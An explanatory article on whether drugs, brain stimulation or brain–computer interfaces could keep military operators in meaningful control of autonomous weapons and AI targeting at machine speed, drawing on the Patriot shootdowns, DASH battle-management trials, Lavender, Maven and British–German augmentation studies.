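# Augmenting the minds of military operators to keep human control at machine speed

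## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when machines set the pace?

Augmenting a military operator means using a drug, brain stimulation or a brain–computer interface to change the attention, speed or judgement of a person who supervises a weapon, a drone or a command system. Air forces have given pilots stimulants since the Second World War to keep them awake. Computers increasingly sense, decide and act at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to follow step by step. Some defence planners now think people will keep control of such systems only if their mental capacity rises too. Others think machines are already too fast for augmentation to close the gap, or that armed forces can keep control without altering anyone's brain.

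### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target, selects it and attacks it. An operator in the loop must approve each attack. An operator on the loop can watch the system and stop it, and an operator out of the loop can do neither. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) matches existing weapons to each position.

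A fighter pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees the target and cannot recall the missile after launch, but is still in the loop because the pilot chose what it would hit. A computer builds a picture from radar returns. The pilot considers that picture along with the other aircraft's height, speed and reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal, then decides whether to shoot.

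Aegis, the air and missile defence system on US Navy ships, has a mode that puts its crew on the loop. The system fires at incoming threats that meet criteria people have programmed, while the crew monitors it and can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing such defences, because a missile attack leaves no time to approve each shot. They also conceded that the crew may be too slow to prevent a mistaken shot and may only be able to stop the ones after it.

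The operator of the Israeli Harpy is out of the loop. The operator launches it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. The operator knows that it will attack a radar, but not which one.

Official US usage is close to this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or fully autonomous by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The terms apply to individual functions, so a drone may fly itself without approval and still need a person's permission to fire.

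The labels don't indicate whether the person has time to act. A crew member with a stop button and half a second to press it still counts as on the loop. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop concept suited simpler, linear systems and has become less useful as systems have grown more complex. The labels are still useful for describing who has which permission, as long as nobody assumes that a person with permission to act is also able to.

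### The case for a faster cycle

Military thinking about speed owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor. In briefings collected in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd treated conflict as a contest between opponents who each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers usually call the OODA loop. A pilot observes another aircraft turning, orients by using training and experience to make sense of the turn, decides on a response and acts on it. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

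Boyd saw the same pattern in the duels between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters over Korea, in Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and in the German breakthrough of 1940. In slides reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), he advises a force to work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better, to get inside the opponent's cycle, because this makes the force's behaviour look ambiguous and confuses the opponent.

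Suppose one pilot completes a cycle in four seconds and the other needs ten. By the time the slower pilot acts, the faster one has changed the situation twice, so the slower pilot's action no longer fits. The slower pilot must then observe and orient again, and falls further behind. Military writers call this effect *disruption*. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, the side that "turns inside" its opponent's cycle gains the initiative by forcing the opponent to start over.

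The advantage is relative, because a force that automates part of its cycle makes its opponent slower by comparison. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, describes how this leads designers to remove the human decision, which becomes the bottleneck at extreme speeds. A person sets the conditions in advance, and the system then predicts what a threat will do and acts once its confidence passes a preset threshold. White's examples include Aegis and Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence.

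But speed helps only if the orientation is sound. White points out that a loop corrects itself through feedback, whereas a system that goes straight from prediction to action can act quickly on a false picture, including one an enemy has planted.

### Control that deserves the name

Meaningful human control is, as a working definition, human involvement in the use of force that is informed, timely and effective enough for the person to be responsible for the result. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy, and it spread quickly, largely without an agreed meaning. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at what advocates of the idea had said and at how armed forces use weapons now. They arrived at three components:

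- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control is effective in practice.

A person who only presses a button when a light comes on does not have meaningful control. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that control is meaningful only if the person has enough time to take in the context and decide. They compare having too little time to being the passenger in a self-driving car that suddenly hands over the wheel in difficult traffic. The passenger then takes the blame for a crash that the designers made unavoidable.

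There is no fixed minimum time a person needs to exercise meaningful control. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft, relying entirely on sensors and processors, and Horowitz and Scharre still count that as meaningful control. Seconds can be enough for a familiar choice about one target, but may not be enough for an unfamiliar choice among many.

Ethicists want such control chiefly because somebody should answer for wrongful deaths. If a malfunctioning weapon picks the wrong target, and no person chose that target, there may be nobody to hold accountable. Many also hold that weighing civilian lives against military gain is a moral judgement which a person ought to make, however well a machine might imitate it. (What control requires philosophically is a matter of dispute, and US policy avoids the phrase altogether in favour of "appropriate levels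 of human judgment".)

Soldiers have their own reasons to want control of their weapons. A weapon they cannot control may waste ammunition, start a fight nobody ordered or kill people on their own side. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, recalls cases in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies. Enemark thinks they probably failed because they trusted the machine too much. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Haste makes this worse, since an operator who cannot keep up may feel forced to trust the system.

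The two camps want control for overlapping reasons, but to different degrees. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a military's tolerance for risk varies, and that a military afraid of falling behind its rivals might accept less control over its weapons.

### What augmentation could change in an operator

*Human Augmentation* (2021), a UK Ministry of Defence study by British and German defence planners, defines human augmentation as the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. It divides augmentation into optimisation, which raises performance up to a person's biological limit, and enhancement, which raises it beyond that limit. The study does not represent government policy.

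The study uses eyesight to illustrate the difference between optimisation and enhancement. Glasses and laser surgery optimise sight because they usually bring it up to what the person's biology allows, while binoculars and night-vision goggles enhance it beyond that level. The category depends on the result rather than the method, so laser surgery counts as optimisation even though it is permanent and sophisticated, and binoculars count as enhancement even if a soldier uses them for only a minute. The same device can serve either purpose. For example, a brain–computer interface might help one person recover from a stroke and push a specialist past the normal human range.

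Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025), in *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, keep these definitions and add that optimisation includes restoring performance that has declined during a task. A pilot who takes a wakefulness drug after a sleepless night is therefore optimising. If a rested, healthy operator is already too slow for a system running at machine speed, restoring a tired operator to a rested state still leaves them too slow.

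The methods make more sense when sorted by what they could change.

Staying awake is the oldest aim of augmentation. The usual drug for this today is modafinil, which doctors also prescribe for narcolepsy. Casey and colleagues report that stimulating nerves outside the brain also helps sleep-deprived people stay awake.

Even a person who is wide awake detects fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. One candidate remedy is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak constant current through the scalp to alter how readily brain cells fire.

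Handling several tasks at once depends on dividing and switching attention. The relevant measure is throughput, the number of bits of task information a person handles correctly per second. Brain stimulation may help here too, since Casey and colleagues list executive functioning, the mental control that governs planning and switching, among the things it might improve.

Brain–computer interfaces could help operators react faster. Such a device reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. An operator using one could in principle give a command without moving a hand or speaking, and receive data without reading a screen. Surgeons can implant the device, or the operator can wear it on the scalp, where the skull weakens the signal. Drugs are poorly suited to this purpose because, as Enemark observes, they need time to take effect, so they cannot help an operator who has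 just been surprised.

The argument about control depends most on improving operators' judgment, which is also the hardest change to specify. The British and German planners suggest that brain interfaces linked to machine learning could improve both the speed and the quality of decisions, but one can improve without the other. Casey and colleagues caution that stimulation may raise one mental function while lowering another that the mission also depends on, or raise attention now but cause a slump later.

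### One pilot and five drones

Under the "loyal wingman" concept, armed drones carrying AI software fly beside a crewed fighter. According to The War Zone's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*, US Air Force pilots would take as many as five of them into contested airspace as weapons carriers, jammers, scouts and decoys. Frank Kendall, when he was secretary of the US Air Force, compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The pilot would give the drones instructions rather than steer them. These might be to fly in a certain direction and search for certain objects, and the pilot could take over a drone's functions if necessary. Because the drones fly close by, their radio links to the pilot are short, which makes them harder for an enemy to jam.

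The concept is already being tested. Seck (2026) reports in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* that the US Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 such drones, and Air Force Materiel Command announced a live-fire test in July 2026. Two trials with pilots used one drone per crewed aircraft, an easier ratio than one to five. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes a test in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two autonomous drones so that researchers could study the pilots' workload. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes another in which a pilot commanded one airborne drone from the cockpit of a parked F-35.

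Suppose the pilot is in a fight with all five drones to command, while also flying a jet and watching for missiles. The drones' software tags a group of aircraft as hostile and gives the pilot a list of targets, one of which is a civilian airliner. The enemy may shoot first while the pilot checks every target. But if the pilot approves the list at a glance, the software has in effect chosen who dies, even though the pilot is formally in the loop. There are four broad responses to this problem.

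An air force could augment the pilot with a drug or brain stimulation, which might keep the pilot alert enough to notice the odd entry on the list. A brain–computer interface would go further by sending the drones' data directly to the pilot's brain and reading the pilot's veto directly from it. Enemark notes that reactions in the brain are typically faster than body movements, so the order to spare the airliner might arrive sooner.

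Engineers could instead slow the machines and leave the pilot's brain as it is. They might limit how fast the drones' software processes data, so that targets reach the pilot at a rate a person can examine.

The human decision could also come earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which a person exercises before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it happens. Prior control gives the person more time to think but less knowledge of the situation than real-time control. Before take-off, a commander could restrict the drones to a set area, period and types of target, and so rule out the airspace that airliners use. Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, want to take this further. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that a veto over the final strike comes too late, because the software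 has already positioned forces and ranked targets, while approving every step would sacrifice the software's speed. They would write the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities that shape each automated choice.

Or the air force could let the drones select and attack targets without human approval. At a 2022 air show, an executive of the arms maker Raytheon imagined a pilot sending drones close to an enemy position to "just fire at will". Machines may also take over only partly or temporarily. Enemark describes plans for Tempest, a future British fighter, in which helmet sensors would monitor the pilot's brain signals and the AI could take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or lost consciousness.

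A single sortie can combine these responses. A pilot could fly with drones whose search area a commander fixed that morning, take modafinil for a long patrol, and let the drones shoot down incoming missiles without being told to.

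## How little time does fast combat leave for a human decision?

The time for a decision runs from the moment a sensor detects something to the last moment when acting still helps. A person gets only part of that time, because the sensor must first confirm that there is an object and a computer must turn the readings into a symbol on a screen. The operator has the rest to work out what the symbol means, decide what to do and do it.

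### Where the seconds go

Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres per second comes into radar view 27 kilometres from a ship. It will hit in 30 seconds. If the ship's interceptor must leave its launcher at least 12 seconds before impact, the last useful moment comes 18 seconds after detection. All these figures are illustrative, as is this division of the 18 seconds:

| Step | What happens | Seconds | Who does it |
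|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The radar confirms an object and measures its course | 4 | Machine |
| Display | The computer classifies the object and puts a symbol on the screen | 1 | Machine |
| Understanding | The operator works out what the object probably is and what else is nearby | 6 | Person |
| Deliberation | The operator weighs whether to fire | 5 | Person |
| Action | The operator gives the command | 2 | Person |

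The person takes 13 of the 18 seconds. Making the radar and the computer instantaneous would save only five seconds, so designers who want a faster system look at the human steps.

If the missile flew twice as fast, it would hit in 15 seconds. The last useful moment to respond would come after three seconds, but the machines alone need five, so even an operator who took no time at all would be too late. Augmentation could therefore help only when the window is slightly too short for an ordinary person. If a drug or brain stimulation cut a fifth off the operator's 13 seconds, the crew could cope with windows of about 15.5 seconds instead of 18. Even an augmented operator would be too slow for anything much shorter.

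Some real decision windows are shorter than that. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down in January 2020 with a Tor-M1, a Russian-built short-range air defence system, killing all 176 people on board. The Tor-M1 can launch a missile as little as eight seconds after identifying a target, and the crew had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw on its radar. Their superiors had warned them that cruise missiles were on the way. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to get authorisation from higher up, but jamming or heavy radio traffic blocked the request. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor all pointed to an airliner, but the crew hardly had time to put those clues together.

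Faster machines can also give people more time. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI cut the delay in sending threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes sooner has more time to think about how to respond.

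### When decisions arrive faster than a person can make them

An operator may have enough time for any one decision and still fall behind because there are too many. If *r* decisions arrive per second and each takes *t* seconds, the share of the operator's time they take up is *r* × *t*, and the operator keeps up only while this is below 1.

If each of the pilot's five drones requests a decision every 30 seconds (again an illustrative figure), a request arrives every six seconds, and the pilot must spend less than six seconds on each to keep up. At eight seconds per decision, the pilot answers seven and a half of the ten requests that arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 25 requests are waiting, and many of them concern situations that no longer exist.

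Even a pilot who averages under six seconds per decision can fall behind, because requests bunch together. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and decision times vary at random. The average time from request to answer is then *t* / (1 − *r* × *t*), where *t* is the average decision time in seconds and *r* is the average number of requests per second. With one request every six seconds on average, a pilot who averages three seconds per decision answers after six seconds on average, and one who averages five seconds answers after 30.

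Augmentation helps most when a pilot is near the limit of how many decisions they can handle, because a small gain in speed there removes a large delay. Cutting the time per decision from five seconds to four reduces the average delay from 30 seconds to 12. But if the air force then gives that quicker pilot seven drones instead of five, the average delay rises to a minute.

The other remedy is to add people. With *n* operators sharing the work, *r* × *t* must stay below *n*. This works when the decisions are separable and there is time to hand them out, but it fails against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that such an attack needs near-autonomous defences because it could overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each missile themselves. The concession carries some weight because Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot air defence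 system for more than 35 years and came to distrust much of its automation.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base. Both crew members died. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the crew could not see.

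The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) estimates that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. It concludes that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so a crew that thought faster might only have fired sooner.

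The crew lacked information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were much too broad for Iraq. The crew also had no codes loaded for one of the friend-or-foe modes that all coalition aircraft used.

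The second shootdown happened on 2 April, after commanders had tried to build in a pause. According to Hawley, they kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire by itself. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft.

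Hawley was not surprised. He had written a working paper on automated air defence in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything that happened. The general who commissioned a review after the shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People who only monitor a system are slower to notice problems, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 percent of the time and then suddenly act.

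Augmentation is more likely to help here than in a ten-second window. A drug or brain stimulation that kept an operator attentive through the idle hours would shorten the scramble at the end, but the operator would still have to learn what "ready" does in automatic mode. Hawley argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. The Army later taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it didn't lengthen their training much.

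The Patriot crews, a standard example of automation bias, trusted their system too much. Bode and Watts contrast them with the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, who trusted theirs too little. In 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, although its Aegis system was giving the crew correct information about the airliner's flight path. Operators have to know when to believe the machine, and telling them to be more sceptical will not by itself teach them that.

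Sometimes it is a mistake for the operator to intervene at all. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The pilot watches the launch and remains responsible for it. But unlike a launch, identifying an ambiguous object in a crowded sky is not the same task each time and has no known right answer.

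Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and four cases of mistaken shootdowns. They conclude that decades of automation have left operators with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex, so that in some situations human control has become meaningless. They list lack of time as one cause, alongside poor training, too little understanding of the system and the strain of combat. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot and *Vincennes* disasters back to the Pentagon's software buying, in which procurement officials and contractors made choices that set the operators up to fail. If either account is right, augmenting the operator addresses only the last in a long series of causes.

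### Software against human planners

The US Air Force has compared people and software directly in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in spring 2025. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the officer in charge as saying that machine support dramatically cut decision time for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, the AI doubled the number of operational problems that people could address and tripled the number of solutions, with no loss of quality.

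DASH 2, held that summer, tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six industry teams and one military team watched crews do this unaided, built software to help them, and then compared crews with and without it. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave rougher figures, saying the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's ten options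 would not have worked. Claude's example was a weapon with an infrared sensor, proposed for use in cloudy weather.

For DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked on whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with its refuelling, cyber support and protection from air defences. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

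| | Time to produce courses of action | Share viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | under 1 minute | 97% for the best system |

The comparison slightly favours the software because it sets the best machine against typical people. The organisers also added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, so the 97 percent is weak evidence of whether developers had fixed the fault that Claude described. Even so, the gap is very large. If augmentation doubled a planner's speed, the planner would still need more than nine minutes.

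People do not have to produce plans as fast as the software if they can check its plans, but there is a limit to how many they can check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person checking all of one tool's solutions at that rate would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, the software would rank the solutions and show the operator a handful. This would make the workload manageable, but the software would decide which options the operator never sees. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* treats this as a loss of control over reasoning, and warns that oversight may be illusory when a person relies on exactly the same inputs as the machine.

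### Review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for the length of a human review in war is 20 seconds, from the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which a source, who called the human role a "rubber stamp", describes spending about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

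The Israeli military disputes these accounts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's statement that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also reports that an Israeli intelligence office told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". The military and the sources could both be accurate, because the statement describes what the rules require and the sources describe what they did. The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own habit, and no outsider has measured how long reviews took across the army.

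Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the war left no more time for review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) puts the number of people Lavender recommended at 37,000 and argues that the list could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to examine each name. At an hour per name, 50 analysts working eight hours a day would have finished in about three months. Before the war, Fortune (2024) notes, the army allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. Its commanders then widened the list and shortened the review. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, software that produces more targets in a day than people could in a year creates a need for equally rapid authorisation.

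No figure from Ukraine is as widely cited. But in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer sees a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike on Iran.

That strike hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence sources and recommends what to hit. Brennan cites reports of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average, and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

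Reviews could have taken much longer than eighty-six seconds each. A hundred reviewers working in parallel could have spent well over two hours on each of a thousand targets, and the forces could have examined many of them before the war. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that the windows in which operators review targets are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and only the last of these has much to do with speed. A sharper reviewer could not have made up for an outdated record of the site.

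The record so far does not suggest that AI by itself makes targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up the same error.

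### Who sets the pace

"Speed" covers three difficulties: too little time for each decision, too many decisions, and long idle watches that end in a sudden demand. Missile defence suffers from all three. The enemy sets most of the pace, but some of the pressure comes from the defender's own choices. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar was a threat. The Army then used that mode at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. That protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

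Cyber defenders must keep pace with attackers, who are exploiting software flaws sooner after disclosure. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection is less than a minute by 2028. At that pace, requiring a human to approve each repair may make the defence too slow and add little safety, because a reviewer can spot obvious nonsense but cannot retrace the machine's reasoning in time. The article calls this the worst of both options. It also points out that repairing an isolated computer is much easier to hand over to a machine than a lethal strike.

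In air combat, the air force controls only some of the time pressure. Once an enemy pilot fires, the missile's flight time limits how long anyone has to respond. But the air force decides how many drones to give each pilot and how often their software may interrupt, so it controls *r* long before take-off. A long patrol also adds hours of waiting.

Planning leaves commanders the most freedom. If software drafts in one minute what used to take 19, a headquarters can spend the 18 minutes saved checking the draft, or it can bring the deadline forward and check nothing. A rival that also plans faster will push it towards skipping the check. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, by a naval author, argues that the preference for speed is a philosophy inherited from Boyd's loop and that armed forces are free to drop it, though it accepts highly automated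 systems where speed is critical. Feldstein thinks leaders in the Iran war confused the pace and number of strikes with victory. By July, the US commander had reportedly told Washington that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still fighting in late November.

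## Why did British and German planners think augmentation would be needed?

In May 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence's internal think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), and its German counterpart, the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning, published a joint study, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*. It looks ahead to 2050 and proposes closing the gap in speed by working on people as well as machines. Critics were still arguing with it in 2025.

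### How the planners imagined 2050

Work on the UK Ministry of Defence study began in 2019, with help from Swedish and Finnish defence researchers. The Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning's interest goes back to 2013, according to Dengg in *Icarus Wings*, a book from Austria's defence ministry. The office's *Human Enhancement* had the subtitle "A new challenge for armed forces?"

The study represents the view of the two offices but is not government policy. The British government's website has described it as a UK Ministry of Defence "think-piece" to prepare for more detailed research. *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), from UK Strategic Command, which DCDC was part of, describes the study's aim as exploring what the technology could do and preparing defence leaders for it.

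The planners built several possible futures instead of forecasting one. Workshop participants wrote down whatever might influence augmentation and sorted their notes, eventually arriving at 35 factors. They worked out how the factors affect one another and kept the 14 most important, such as cost, safety, ethics and military needs. They then described four to six ways each might develop over 30 years. Military needs, for example, might come to mean an arms race, rogue nations or enhanced mercenaries. Even four possibilities per factor give more than 268 million combinations, so the planners used software to discard the self-contradictory ones and group the rest.

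The planners turned the results into seven scenarios and picked the four that seemed most relevant to war. In one, serious side effects lead the West to ban invasive augmentation for everyone except soldiers, police and security services. In another, augmentation is the only way to survive an engineered virus that has killed billions. In the other two, augmentation has become cheap, safe and widely accepted, but rivalry between states or the risk of war persists. For each scenario, they asked what opportunities and threats it would bring and how well their own countries could respond.

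Augmentation works in all four of these worlds, though it sometimes harms the people who use it. The exercise is a reasonable way to explore how effective augmentation would change armed forces, but it cannot show that they will need it. The planners rely on a separate argument for that.

### The argument for augmentation

The planners start from the premise that the data, complexity and speed of war are outgrowing human abilities. Commanders receive more data than they can process. War has become more complex because it now spans more domains, and because media and sensors can turn a local incident into a strategic problem almost at once. It also increasingly moves faster than a person can observe, orient, decide and act, and the planners give the example of a missile that flies close to the Earth at a mile per second.

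The planners still expect people to have a role in war. Somebody has to step in when something unforeseen happens, and the planners consider people unrivalled "for now" in general intelligence. (That qualification matters more today than in 2021, because AI systems have become much more general.) They also expect society to limit how quickly armed forces hand over to machines.

Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an automated early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged that the report was false. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The planners credit him with averting a nuclear war. No one can know whether he did, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but the case shows a person using context that the machine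 lacked.

The planners reason that if machines are faster and people are more adaptable, the advantage will go to whoever combines them best, not necessarily to whoever has the most advanced technology. This is the idea behind human-machine teaming, the doctrine of having people and machines each do what they do better. The planners complain that discussion of teaming has focused on the machine, and they present augmentation as the "binding agent" that would join people and machines. For instance, one person could direct many more uncrewed systems, but only with much better interfaces to them. The planners also warn that countries that hold back from augmentation may lose out to those that don't.

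### What they expected for operators

The planners expect mental load to rise, especially for people in command and control, and they see augmentation as a way to prevent overload. One of their suggestions is that bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse large sets of biological data, might help recruiters identify people with an aptitude for command posts.

In the short term, they suggest using non-invasive brain interfaces to monitor people's mental workload. This wouldn't make anyone think faster, but a headquarters could use the readings to improve its procedures and training. For example, if staff became overloaded whenever two kinds of report arrived together, the headquarters could send the reports to different people.

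Their longer-term, more ambitious ideas include brain interfaces that might link everyone in a headquarters, giving them a completely shared picture of the battle, or connect people to AI systems that interpret complicated data for them.

The technology review in the UK Ministry of Defence study makes these forecasts hard to accept. To put a shared picture directly into people's brains, an interface would have to send signals as well as read them, and the reviewers did not expect two-way brain–computer interfaces by 2050. They also found no evidence so far that biomedical methods can produce superhuman cognition, though they thought collaboration with AI was promising. They expected brain stimulation to have only modest effects. They said drugs mostly act on simple functions such as alertness and memory, and may help weaker performers but hinder stronger ones.

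The planners were more careful about priorities. They plotted 11 fields on a matrix according to how much each could change performance and how difficult its policy questions were, and marked how mature each one was. These are their conclusions on the fields most relevant to operators:

| Field | Assessment in 2021 | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, nutrition and training | Large gains at low cost, with little ethical risk | Get these right first |
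| Bioinformatics and performance data | High potential, fairly uncontroversial and useful to the other fields | Focus research here |
| Drugs | Modest effects, which side effects often cancel out | Follow new developments closely |
| Brain interfaces and genetic engineering | Potentially the largest effects, but immature and difficult for policymakers | Monitor closely and be ready to act |

The planners regard sophisticated augmentation as a poor use of resources if it only makes up for avoidable shortfalls. On this advice, an air force whose drone operators keep missing things at four in the morning should review its shift rota before considering brain stimulation. The planners think wearable sensors could eventually help tailor sleep and diet to each person. But they admit that researchers have not yet properly documented the precise effects of sleep, nutrition and hydration, and that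 good sleep is difficult to arrange on operations.

They also warn that an augmentation might make a commander more intelligent but worse at dealing with people, or more likely to make unethical decisions.

### Human-machine teaming without augmentation

Three years earlier, DCDC had looked at the same problem in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) and expected better interfaces and a better division of labour to solve it. *Human-Machine Teaming* is a joint concept note, a document meant to guide how the armed forces develop. It looks ahead to 2035 and covers only narrow AI, which handles specific tasks. It states that its assumptions will no longer hold once machines approach general intelligence.

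The planners suggest assigning work according to how easily someone could write rules for it. Machines should sort large amounts of structured data, for example, while people deal with ambiguity. A soldier attacking through a town may have to decide whether a person holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The planners expect such tasks to be among the last to be automated.

Their favourite illustration is a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs using three computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the way the amateurs worked with their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example is weaker evidence about the future than it seemed in 2018. It still shows that people can get more out of a machine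 by changing how they use it.

The note also gives figures for how much one operator can handle. In 2016 trials by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company Qinetiq, operators could cope with up to four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. They could watch four video feeds from circling drones. But flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all their attention, and they ignored the other systems, intentionally or not. Other trials found that an operator could control 80 or more drones if the swarm behaved like a single unit.

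By this measure, a fighter pilot with five loyal wingman drones is already at the limit, without counting the work of flying the jet. The 2018 paper proposes varying how much the drones do on their own. The pilot could leave four on routine tasks and concentrate on the fifth, with alerts early enough to understand a problem and act on it. The paper also proposes systems that monitor the operator's workload and take over some of it when the operator is struggling.

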